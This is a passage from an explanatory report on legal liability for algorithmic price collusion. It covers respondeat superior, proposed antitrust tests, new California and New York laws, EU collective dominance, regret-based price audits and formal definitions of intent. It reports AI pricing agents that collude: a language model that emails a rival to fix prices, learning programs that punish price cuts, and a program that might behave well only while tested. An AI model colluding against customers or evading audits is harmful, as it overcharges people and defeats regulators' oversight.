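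### Making the firm answer for its agent

A model can't go to prison or pay a fine, so Asil and Wollmann turn to *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for what its agents do at work. The Supreme Court applied it to corporate crime in a 1909 case against a railway. For the firm to be liable, the agent must have acted within the scope of its authority and at least partly to benefit the firm. Setting prices was the job of Firm A's model, and it set them to maximise the firm's profit.

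A firm can be liable for its agent's conduct even if it didn't know about the conduct or had forbidden it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent joined a boycott of suppliers after his managers told him to stay out of it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction. Telling a model to obey antitrust law would therefore not give a firm a complete defence if the model fixed prices anyway.

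Asil and Wollmann also cite *Hilton Hotels* as a case in which a firm was guilty although the court identified no guilty human. But a human had knowingly taken part in the boycott, so the case doesn't show whether a firm is guilty when no human knew of the collusion.

Asil and Wollmann's argument for convicting firm A is weakest where it relies on *respondeat superior*, which transfers an agent's crime to the employer. If a program can't commit a crime under the law, there is nothing to transfer. They propose treating the model as an "artificial agent" that has no legal rights but can still agree and intend. If a court instead calls it a tool, the email becomes firm A's own act, but prosecutors must prove that a person had the criminal knowledge. Customers suing for damages would have an easier case because they must prove the agreement but not criminal intent.

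### If no email is sent

Suppose the two firms' programs learn to keep prices high without sending any messages, as in Harrington's example of the two booksellers. A plaintiff with only circumstantial evidence needs something that tends to rule out independent action. Harrington points out that the managers did act independently when they adopted their software, so better evidence would only confirm this. He concludes that the managers have not broken section 1.

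Harrington proposes a different rule for software. Unlike a manager's strategy, a program's strategy is in its code, so he would prohibit outright pricing algorithms that support supracompetitive prices. Authorities could prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding data into the program and recording the prices it chose. They wouldn't have to prove an agreement or anyone's intent.

The 2020 Q-learning experiment illustrates how such a test might work. Suppose a program has just charged 1.78. The table shows the price it charges next if its rival also charged 1.78, and if the rival charged slightly less. The figures for the profit-maximiser follow from the experiment's demand formula.

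| Program | Next price if rival charged 1.78 | Next price if rival charged 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises current profit only | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| Trained Q-learning seller (average) | 1.78 | 1.54 |
| Copies its rival's last price | 1.78 | 1.74 |

When a rival cuts its price by 0.04, the Q-learning seller cuts its own by 0.24, which ordinary competition doesn't explain. But this test for collusion isn't conclusive. In the experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, most sellers also cut their prices when a rival *raised* its price. The copying program can also keep prices high without showing a sudden drop.

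Harrington leaves the exact list of prohibited properties to future research and calls the practicality of his approach an open question. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition".

### An agreement without shared intent

Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that the Sherman Act already covers such programs. Courts tolerate tacit collusion between human managers because it is hard to prove and remedy. Sethi thinks software removes both problems, because a court can test a program and order the firm to retrain or delete it.

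The legal argument depends on distinguishing tacit collusion from tacit *agreement*. The Supreme Court has said that an unlawful agreement can be "tacit or express". Sethi treats a tacit agreement as coordination through an avoidable step that has no adequate benefit for customers and that a court could forbid.

In *United States v. Foley* (1979), an estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7% and didn't care what they did. Several then raised theirs. In the 1990s, airlines used a shared database to announce fare increases in advance, then postponed them if rivals didn't follow. The Justice Department obtained a settlement that restricted the practice. Sethi considers deploying a program that punishes price cuts another avoidable step of this kind.

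The estate agent and the airlines sent information to their competitors, but a bookseller who installs a learning program has sent only her prices, and may not know that her competitor has a program too. She could have chosen not to install it, but that doesn't make her decision part of an agreement.

Sethi replies that courts should define agreement by its economic effects, and that shared intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for antitrust liability. It isn't sufficient because a firm doesn't break section 1 by openly hoping that rivals will follow its prices. To show that it isn't necessary, Sethi cites cases in which the Supreme Court refused to let good motives excuse a restraint. In one, lawyers had jointly refused to take cases until their pay went up. But those lawyers had plainly agreed on their boycott, so the case doesn't show that firms can agree without anyone meaning to.

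The argument from deterrence is more persuasive. Firms are already responsible for their employees, so they train and supervise them. If firms were also responsible for their pricing programs, they would have a reason to test those programs. This is a good case for negligence liability, but *Gypsum* rules out a criminal conviction based on negligence.

Sethi suggests testing a learning program by running a copy in a simulated market to see whether it repeatedly learns to reward high prices and punish low ones. A court could then forbid the program from using its rivals' past prices, or require the developer to reduce the program's reward whenever its strategy resembled collusion.

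The evidence is mixed on whether removing past prices prevents collusion. Q-learning sellers without memory priced almost competitively in the 2020 experiment. But Sethi would still let a program respond to a rival's *current* price, and Klein's sellers, which took turns setting prices, learned to collude with only that information. The firms that Baek and colleagues studied could reach the monopoly price without using any information about their rivals' prices. A court that ordered a firm to stop using rivals' prices might therefore only change how the firm arrives at a high price.

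### Programs that copy prices

The programs need not learn anything. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) examines software that sets prices based solely on a rival's price. Amazon and Walmart offer their sellers such tools for free. A seller picks the competitor to follow, chooses whether to match its price or stay a fixed amount above or below it, and can set upper and lower limits. In research that Schwartz cites, sellers of more than a third of 1,600 best-selling Amazon products very likely used software that tracked the lowest competing price.

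Copying can raise prices in the two-price market from the start of this report. Suppose firm B's software immediately matches whatever firm A charges. If A prices high, each firm earns 6, and if A prices low, each earns 4. Firm A can no longer earn 9 by undercutting, so it prices high. B's owner may have chosen "match" to make sure that nobody was cheaper, and made undercutting pointless without meaning to.

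When both sellers use copying rules, prices depend on how the rules combine. One seller of the biology textbook that reached $24 million on Amazon charged about 1.2706 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 0.9983 times the first seller's. Together, the rules multiplied the price by about 1.268 each day, so it doubled roughly every three days. Neither seller noticed for nearly two months. If each had undercut the other by 1%, the price would have fallen until one of them reached its lower limit.

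A more sophisticated seller can exploit this behaviour. The FTC alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised the price if they were likely to, and reversed the increase if they didn't. According to the complaint, this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. Schwartz notes that the FTC accuses only Amazon of intending to raise prices. The other shops may simply have used software that copied Amazon's prices.

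The FTC brought this claim under section 5 rather than the Sherman Act, and a federal judge refused to dismiss it in September 2024. Sethi explains that the judge treated Nessie as something Amazon did alone, which section 5 covers only if there was anticompetitive intent. If two shops with price-copying software ended up at a high price, neither would have that intent, so Schwartz thinks both would escape liability.

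Sethi would treat a rule that matches rivals' prices as evidence of a tacit agreement, and says an expert could find such a rule by reading the code. Schwartz fears that stretching antitrust law this far would deter useful competition, and proposes that sellers have a duty to make sure their software isn't unreasonably easy for rivals to lead. Schwartz's approach seems better for simple copying. Matching a price cut is often just a way to keep customers, and a court can ask whether a seller took reasonable care without pretending she made an agreement.

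### What the people knew

The US Justice Department looks for intent in people rather than software. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that intent "travels with the human decision" to feed information into a system and rely on it. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) calls the speech the clearest preview yet of how prosecutors will approach pricing algorithms and AI, though Glad said he was not previewing a charging theory.

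Glad holds that intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew", regardless of who wrote the code. A conspirator who sends an AI agent to coordinate with a rival's agent is as responsible as one who coordinates in person. Saying "the model did it" doesn't replace compliance, and a lawyer's approval isn't a defence either.

Glad cites Asil and Wollmann in a footnote, but his approach leads to a different result in their example. They find the criminal knowledge in firm A's model, whereas he would look for it in A's manager, who decided to rely on the model but may not have known that it would write to firm B. He said that the question was whether someone *knowingly* used a system to do what they couldn't lawfully do directly, which suggests that his remark about relying on a system doesn't cover her, though it might seem to when read alone.

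The answer would change if she had wanted a deal. If she had told the model to persuade B to raise its prices, she would be as guilty as if she had written the email herself. If she had only hoped that B would follow her prices, and the two programs had kept prices high without communicating, she would not be liable under Harrington's reading of section 1. The FTC could still use evidence of her purpose in a case under section 5.

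Perhaps she wanted only good prices, but read the emails the next morning and left the model running. From then on she knew about the deal and was keeping firm A's side of it, so prosecutors would no longer need to show that the model knew anything. If there were no emails, and she only discovered that the programs were punishing each other's price cuts, her knowledge would not turn tacit collusion into an agreement under the usual reading of section 1. Sethi would say a tacit agreement already existed, whether or not she knew.

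A manager who ignores the risk is a harder case. Suppose she had read in a test report that the model sometimes proposed price-fixing, but gave it an email account anyway and never checked the logs. That is reckless, but recklessness is not enough for a criminal conviction. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if she strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. Her firm could still have to pay customers three times their losses if a civil court treated the model's email as the firm's own. Sethi would hold the firm liable even without an email if its program had learned to collude. If the program only copied prices, Schwartz's duty of care would apply.

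Finally, firm A might have tested the model thoroughly, forbidden it to contact competitors and checked its logs every day, but the supplier then changed the model without telling anyone. Under Asil and Wollmann's argument, the firm would be criminally liable as soon as the model made the deal, because *respondeat superior* doesn't require the employer to be at fault. Nobody at firm A would have had criminal intent under Glad's approach. Making the firm repay its customers would be reasonable, since it received the extra profit, but a criminal conviction would punish it for something its staff had done their best to prevent. Few firms could honestly make this defence now. After published tests in which language models formed cartels, a firm that never tested its agent would have trouble arguing that it could not have known.

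## Rules that do not ask for intent

A legislature that thinks a manager's state of mind is too hard to prove can write a rule that depends less on it, or not at all. California and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. These laws are narrower than Harrington's proposed ban on programs that support prices above the competitive level, and neither clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

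### California: coercion and an easier complaint

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It takes effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2025) and applies to every industry. The bill defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. This definition covers two market stalls that both match the cheapest price in town.

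Having such a pricing algorithm is legal. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal, or while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. The coercion clause mentions no state of mind and requires no agreement between competitors.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, describes coercion as imposing negative consequences on someone who refuses a price. Its examples include financial penalties, hiding a firm's listings and adjusting the algorithm to hurt the firm. If a company like Cendyn punished California hotels in any of these ways for overriding its room rates, guests wouldn't need to show that the hotels had agreed with one another. Scoring hotels on their overrides, as Cendyn allegedly did in Atlantic City, might not count as coercion.

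That draft would also have covered a firm that "knows or should know" it is taking part in a price-fixing scheme. Legislators removed "should know", which is a negligence standard. They had also dropped a ban on programs that use competitors' nonpublic data. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) interprets that decision as a sign that legislators worried about discouraging innovation.

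The larger change is to what a plaintiff must include in a complaint. Federal courts expect plus factors as well as parallel conduct. In California, a complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and it doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent action. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith sum up the law as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". This could matter a lot for pricing software, because plaintiffs usually can't see the code and logs before discovery.

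Harrington's two booksellers would still be safe. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final version, states that firms' own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". If the booksellers had bought the same program from one vendor, and it tracked competitors' prices, it would be a common pricing algorithm even though those prices are public. A customer would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. The customer might argue that a program that starts a price war after every undercut coerces the other bookseller into keeping prices high. That would be a very broad reading of the clause, and a court that accepted it would have trouble explaining why ordinary price matching isn't coercion too.

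### New York: knowing how the software works

New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covers only residential rents. It is aimed at software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analysing them (training an algorithm on them counts), and recommending rents or other terms to a landlord. The text doesn't distinguish between public and private data.

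A landlord who sets rents using such recommendations breaks the law if they do so "knowingly or with reckless disregard". The same standard applies to a vendor that facilitates an agreement not to compete, for example by licensing the software to landlords.

The New York statute treats the landlord's conduct as an unlawful agreement, whether or not she has agreed to anything with another landlord. Tenants there do not have to persuade a court that such an agreement was plausible, as the Atlantic City hotel guests had to.

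The law still has a mental element. On the most natural reading, the landlord must know that her software combines several landlords' data, or ignore a serious risk that it does. She doesn't have to want higher rents or know that the software produces them. A plaintiff could prove this mental element from a contract or a sales brochure, which is far easier than proving a plan to fix prices.

Suppose two landlords each run their own learning program, and each program tracks the other building's advertised rents. Whether the landlords break the law depends on whether collecting rents "from two or more" landlords includes looking up a competitor's advertisements. If it does, each program arguably collects rents from both its owner and the rival, and both landlords could be liable without sharing a vendor. If the landlords must supply the data themselves, neither is liable. The section's heading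 refers to agreements not to compete, which favours the narrower reading. A program that uses only its own landlord's records is legal on either reading, even if it reaches the monopoly price in the way Baek and colleagues describe.

In December 2025, Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* reported that multiple lawsuits were challenging New York's new pricing laws on constitutional and other grounds. The outcome could affect similar bans elsewhere. Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting* lists Jersey City, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle among the cities that have them.

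### Europe: dominance without an agreement

European Union law also prohibits anticompetitive agreements, under Article 101 of the treaty on the EU's functioning. Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published on 3 September, confirm that this "collective dominance" requires no agreement, because tacit coordination can be enough. Authorities have rarely used Article 102 this way, but the Commission adds in a footnote that the increasing use of algorithms may lead to more such findings.

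According to the Commission, coordination depends on four factors. Firms must be able to reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, notice when one of them departs from it, and expect a departure to be unprofitable. Competitors and customers must also be unable to undermine the arrangement. The Commission thinks that algorithms from platforms or other third parties may help dissimilar firms coordinate, and that AI may let firms observe one another in markets that would otherwise be opaque.

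An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone made a threat or retaliated. A credible deterrent is enough, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may qualify. This standard is close to the economists' definition of collusion, and a forced-deviation test would be useful evidence. Most of the Q-learning sellers in the 2020 experiment would probably meet the deterrence condition. The firms that ignored each other's prices would not, because undercutting would have been profitable.

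Being dominant is legal, so an authority must prove abuse as well as dominance. The Commission calls abuse an objective concept that doesn't require intent. But its guidelines cover only exclusionary abuse, which harms competition by hindering competitors. Two programs that charge too much aren't excluding anyone, and their high prices may attract new sellers. Excessive pricing can be a different kind of abuse, but the guidelines contain no test for it.

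The route looks more promising if the two programs price high together and then cut prices sharply to drive out a third seller. Intent could then matter again, because the Commission must prove it for one form of predatory pricing.

### An audit of prices

Posner's practical objection to banning tacit collusion was that a court would have to tell sellers what to charge. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) answer in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a seller should charge roughly the price that earns it most, given what its rivals are charging. They test this by measuring the seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. A seller passes if its regret is low enough for some plausible value of its costs.

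The regulator works from records of real sales. Hartline and colleagues prefer this to reading the code, because a neural network's code gives little information about how the network will behave. They also distrust simulated tests, since a program could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

The toy market can illustrate the audit once we add prices and costs. Suppose a unit costs 1, the low price is 2 and the high price is 3. To match the profits given earlier, a firm must sell 3 units when both firms charge 3, and 9 units when it alone charges 2. The rival charges 3 in all 1,000 periods. In each period, the seller's program chooses 3 with 95% probability and 2 with 5% probability, and logs its probabilities, prices and sales.

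The regulator first estimates how many units the seller would have sold per period if it had always charged the low price. The seller charged that price about 50 times and sold 9 units each time. Since the low price had a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, the regulator counts each of those periods 20 times. That gives 50 × 9 × 20 = 9,000 units over 1,000 periods, or 9 per period. The same method gives 3 units per period for the high price.

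Next the regulator calculates how much more the seller would have earned if it had charged 2 every time it charged 3. That amount depends on the seller's unit cost, which the regulator may not know.

| Assumed unit cost | Profit at a price of 3 | Profit at a price of 2 | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the true cost) | 6.0 | 9.0 | 2.85 |
| 1.20 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.71 |
| 1.50 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

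(The regret is 95% of the difference in profit, because the seller already charged 2 in the other periods.)

The regulator uses the plausible cost that is most favourable to the seller. If the cost must lie between 0.90 and 1.20, the seller's regret is at least 1.71, so it fails if the limit is 1. If the regulator can't rule out a cost of 1.50, the seller passes, because a competitive seller with that cost could have charged the same price.

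In the 2020 Q-learning market, a unit costs 1, but two sellers charging 1.78 would look competitive to a regulator who thought it cost about 1.35. The regulator would therefore need a fairly good estimate of costs, but not an exact figure.

Swap regret takes the rival's prices as given, so a patient seller fails the audit even if grim trigger gives it good reason to keep its price at 3. A seller that never learned that undercutting is profitable also fails. Hartline and colleagues accept both results because they regard high prices that depend on rivals' reactions as collusion, and persistent regret as a mistake that a good pricing program wouldn't make. The audit is therefore broader than the economists' definition of collusion.

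### Experiments, data and wrong verdicts

The original audit works only if the program tries each price occasionally. In the toy market, a competitive seller charging 2 against a rival that also charges 2 would have to try 3 now and then, earning 1 instead of 4 each time. Doing so in 5% of periods would cost it nearly 4% of its profit.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes this requirement by making a pessimistic assumption about prices the seller never tried. The regulator assumes that an untried price would have sold as many units as the next lower price the seller did try. This adds at most a cent per unit to the regret of a shop that charges 2.99 and avoids 3.00. But if the competitive seller in the toy market never tried 3, the regulator would assume it could have sold 4 units at that price, for a profit of 8 instead of 4, so an honest seller would fail for not experimenting.

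The audit also needs a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of periods is sufficient:

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest price, m is the smallest probability with which the program chooses any price, and α is the allowed chance of error. A seller with regret of at most r should pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost should fail. (The formula assumes that sales are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

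For the two-price example, with a limit of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 52 million periods, or about a century at one price a minute. If the program charged a price of 2 in 20% of periods instead of 5%, the audit would need about 4.3 million. These are worst-case figures, so a real audit might need far fewer periods. But the regulator adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, so a seller with too little data fails the audit even if it was competing. The refined paper acknowledges that the bound is large and recommends the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

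Some competitive or mistaken sellers would fail the audit even with enough data. In Baek and colleagues' two-firm example, where costs are zero, a firm that charged the monopoly price by mistake would pass only if the regulator thought its unit cost might be 0.50. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, which fits petrol stations poorly.

Other sellers would pass when they shouldn't. The refined paper simulates two Q-learning sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. But if the regulator accepted that its cost might be as high as 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed, even though its program had been given the true cost. The paper suggests that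 regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and that software vendors log the costs their customers enter.

### Should an accident be an offence?

The refined paper describes a seller who flips a coin to decide whether to run a colluding program or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, she passes the audit, even if the regulator knows about the coin. The verdict depends only on what the program did, not on whether a seller was willing to collude or sincerely wished to avoid it.

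There are good reasons to judge sellers without considering their intent. Customers overpay by the same amount whatever the seller had in mind, and the seller keeps the extra profit. When two independent learning programs set the prices, there may be no motive to find. A rule based on intent also rewards a manager for buying software she can't understand and never asking what it does.

Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, argues that lawyers have been too quick to analyse pricing algorithms as if they were people colluding. She wants regulators to look at the structure of these systems, including their ability to commit to a strategy, the data they use and their reliance on outside suppliers. Rules on data or design are more practical than an audit in one respect, because a developer can check that a program complies before it sets any prices. But they can fail to cover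 high prices that arise in other ways. New York's law, for example, would not apply to a program that uses only the records of its own landlord.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 325 because they thought its vague terms would discourage firms from using helpful software. They said smaller firms would suffer most, since those firms rely on such tools to compete with larger ones that have more data. This objection was stronger against the earlier draft, whose definition could have covered separately designed programs trained on similar data. The final law creates a milder version of the same problem, because a small shop that buys a program has to consider whether the vendor's conduct could involve it in a lawsuit, while a large retailer that builds its own is unaffected.

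A more serious concern is that a rule that looks only at prices could punish accidents. In Baek and colleagues' simulations, identical code in the same market sometimes stayed near the competitive price and sometimes moved close to the monopoly price. Managers who had made identical choices would therefore be guilty or innocent by chance. It seems fair to make the unlucky ones repay the extra profit they earned through a fault in their software, but not to fine or imprison them. The Cartwright Act already makes a similar distinction, because customers can sue for three times their losses, but criminal punishment requires that someone *knowingly* took part in a conspiracy.

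A regret limit at least gives sellers a duty they can meet whatever their rivals do. A ban on collusion wouldn't, because each program's behaviour depends partly on its rivals'. But a seller can't be sure beforehand that its program will meet the limit, and the audit makes too many mistakes for one failure to justify a penalty. After a first failure, a regulator could show the seller the result and order it to change the program. If the seller left the program unchanged, it could no longer claim that the high prices were accidental.

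## Formal tests of intent and shared blame

A regulator can audit prices without considering intent, but a criminal court can't ignore it. Whether a program can intend anything is hard to settle without a definition of intent that applies to code, and several computer scientists have tried to write an exact one. Their main test is whether an agent would still act the same way if it were going to get a certain result whatever it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them in order to make them grow.

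### If the rival's price were certain

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into mathematics. They describe a situation with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. They add probabilities for the agent's beliefs and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the agent. An agent that takes action a intends to affect a variable O if, for some alternative a′,

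expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ when O keeps the value that a would give it.

In other words, once O is certain, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer a. O can also be a set of variables, provided that no smaller part of the set is enough on its own. This condition excludes side effects. The agent intends whichever possible value of O it likes best. A surgeon who performs a risky operation therefore intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

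In the toy market, when two sellers use grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.9, each seller gets 60 from keeping its price high and 45 from undercutting. If the rival would charge the high price forever, whatever the seller did, undercutting would earn 9 in every period, which is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. That is more than the 60 from keeping the price high, so the seller was keeping its own price high in order to keep its rival's price high.

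By contrast, the program that stopped exploring too early estimates that the high price earns 6 and the low price 4.5. Neither estimate includes how a rival reacts, so the program would have no reason to change its price even if it were certain of the rival's future prices. It kept its price high by mistake, not to influence its rival. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their version of the definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can affect.

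The rule about sets matters when a seller has two reasons for its price. Suppose the high price also gives a shop an exclusive image worth 5 a period, which any price cut would destroy. Keeping the price high is now worth 110. Undercutting would be worth 90 if only the rival's price were certain, and 95 if only the image were certain, so the seller would keep its price high in either case. If both were certain, undercutting would be worth 140, and the seller would undercut. The seller therefore intends both results, but an investigator who tested one reason at a time would conclude that it intends neither.

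A firm can intend to keep a rival's price high without colluding. In the market based on Brown and MacKay's work, the slower firm charges 0.714 because it expects its faster rival to reply with 0.679. If the rival would charge 0.679 whatever the slower firm did, the slower firm would earn the most by charging 0.670. It therefore charges more partly to raise its rival's price, but neither firm is threatening the other. A shopkeeper who lawfully avoids undercutting because she fears a price war has the same intention.

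The answer also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, she intends to kill him. In a pricing case, an expert who modelled "the market price" as a single variable couldn't test whether one firm was trying to influence the other.

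### A frozen program cannot re-plan

To use this definition, an investigator needs to know the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version that needs neither. The investigator makes the outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, the model intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

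The method assumes an agent that chooses a new policy whenever the world changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. A language model can adapt to a new sentence in its prompt, but a trained Q-learning seller can't adapt once its learning is switched off. If an experimenter keeps the rival's price high, a grim-trigger seller keeps pricing high too, because it only ever sees that both sellers have just priced high.

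The result therefore depends on when the experimenter makes the rival's price certain:

| Where the rival's price becomes certain | Seller using grim trigger | Seller that never learned what undercutting earns |
|---|---|---|
| After training, with the program frozen | Stays high | Stays high |
| Throughout training | Learns to undercut | Learns to undercut, if it explores enough |
| In the program's own estimates | Would undercut (63 against 60) | Stays high (6 against 4.5) |

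Under the first version neither seller has intent, and under the second both do, so these two versions can't be used to distinguish the sellers. The third version involves editing the table. A grim-trigger seller's entry for undercutting is 9 + 0.9 × 40 = 45, where 40 is the value of a future in which both sellers price low. If the rival were certain to price high next period, that future would be worth 60, and undercutting would be worth 9 + 0.9 × 60 = 63. The other seller's entries contain no future value to replace.

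That calculation is easy with a small table, but much harder with a neural network. Restarting training from a saved version is a more practical way to let a program re-plan.

Timing also matters in law. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, holds that a result counts as intended only if the agent intended it when it acted. Ashton notes that learning methods like Q-learning don't explicitly plan far ahead, but do so implicitly, because later rewards change how they value earlier states. A program with a fixed policy is arguably committed to its future actions. On that view, a firm that deploys a frozen grim-trigger program has deployed a commitment to punish price cuts, even if no rival ever cuts its price.

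Ashton describes *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which a software failure led two parties' programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew that the other was mistaken. Because the programs were deterministic, the court examined the programmer's state of mind when writing the code, months before the trades. That approach is harder to apply to a learned pricing rule because no programmer chose the prices in the table, although someone did choose to stop training and deploy that version.

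### Results that an agent foresees but doesn't want

Another problem is that the law sometimes treats a result as intended even though nobody wanted it. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton considers a plane owner who blows up his own plane for the insurance money. He would plant the bomb even if the passengers were certain to die anyway, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he doesn't intend their deaths. An English court could still convict him of murder, because he knew they would almost certainly die if the bomb exploded.

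Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it roughly matches the American category of knowledge. In Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it intends some other result and believes the side effect is almost certain, either once it acts or once its plan succeeds. The second alternative prevents the plane owner from escaping blame by using a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. To apply the definition, an investigator needs the agent's probabilities but not its utility function.

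The definition would cover some of the harm from high prices. The seller makes its profit by charging customers more, and Ashton counts the necessary steps towards an intended result as directly intended. Other customers stop buying because the price is too high. The seller would rather keep them, but if it estimates that it will almost certainly lose some of them, it obliquely intends that loss.

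Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad, though. An agent can meet it by choosing an action when it believed another was less likely to cause the result. The plane owner could have left the bomb at home, so he would count as directly intending the deaths, and there would be little need for a separate category of oblique intent. Ashton defends this part of the definition by saying it reflects how courts infer a purpose from what people do. But choosing the action more likely to cause a result is better treated as evidence of an aim than as part of the definition.

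### Adapting without understanding

A thermostat would pass the behavioural test, because it turns on the heating when a room is cold and would leave it off if the room were certain to stay warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they think it fits best when a system behaves like a rational agent across many situations. That makes intent a matter of degree, which is awkward for a court that has to convict or acquit.

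Ashton argues that intent doesn't require a human mind, since crows make tools, swarming bees choose new homes and the law already recognises crimes by companies. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, avoid this question by treating a program's goals as evidence of what its makers intended. They would look for those goals in its reward function, its objective and its fine-tuning data. This approach seems more useful to a court, but a reward for profit is weak evidence, because competitive firms want profit too. A reward function that rewarded a program whenever its rival's price rose, on top of its reward for profit, would be much stronger evidence.

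Another difficulty is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent crosses a level to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right. An agent trained only on such levels looks as if it is trying to get the coin. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in many places did go for the coin, but nobody could have told the two kinds apart by watching them play ordinary levels.

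Pricing programs can be just as hard to tell apart. A program may keep its price high because it predicts that a cut would bring retaliation, because it copies its rival's last price, or because its training text described price wars as ruinous. The copying program would still price high if its rival's price were certain to stay high, so its high price isn't an attempt to influence the rival, though its owner may have chosen it for that purpose.

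Changing a prompt can also alter more than the investigator intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Someone applying the behavioural test naively would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

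The same thing could happen if an investigator told a language-model seller that its rival had signed a contract to keep its price high. The model might lower its price because the word "contract" triggered an association with antitrust law. The investigator could check this by repeating the test with a contract that left the rival free to change its price.

### When no single agent makes the difference

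Even a perfect test of one agent's intent would be of limited help when the harm depends on what many agents do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner score an agent's blame by how much more likely its action made a bad outcome than some alternative would have, and they lower the score if the alternative would have been a burden to the agent. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so holding back would change almost nothing, and his blame is close to zero even though the fishermen together kill all the fish.

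Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to calculate the group's blame first:

group blame = (P₁ − P₂) × (N − C) / N

P₁ is the probability of the bad outcome as things stood, and P₂ is what that probability would have been if the group had coordinated to prevent it. C is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how much that cost excuses the group. If the group could have coordinated in several ways, its blame is the highest value that any of them gives. Fishermen would get a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, but little if they had no common language.

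They then divide the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds members to the group one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the group's blame. In one example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. By one member's estimates, the committee's blame is 0.390 and her own share, for voting no, is 0.073. If she had voted yes, her share would still be 0.022, because she could have put more pressure on the others.

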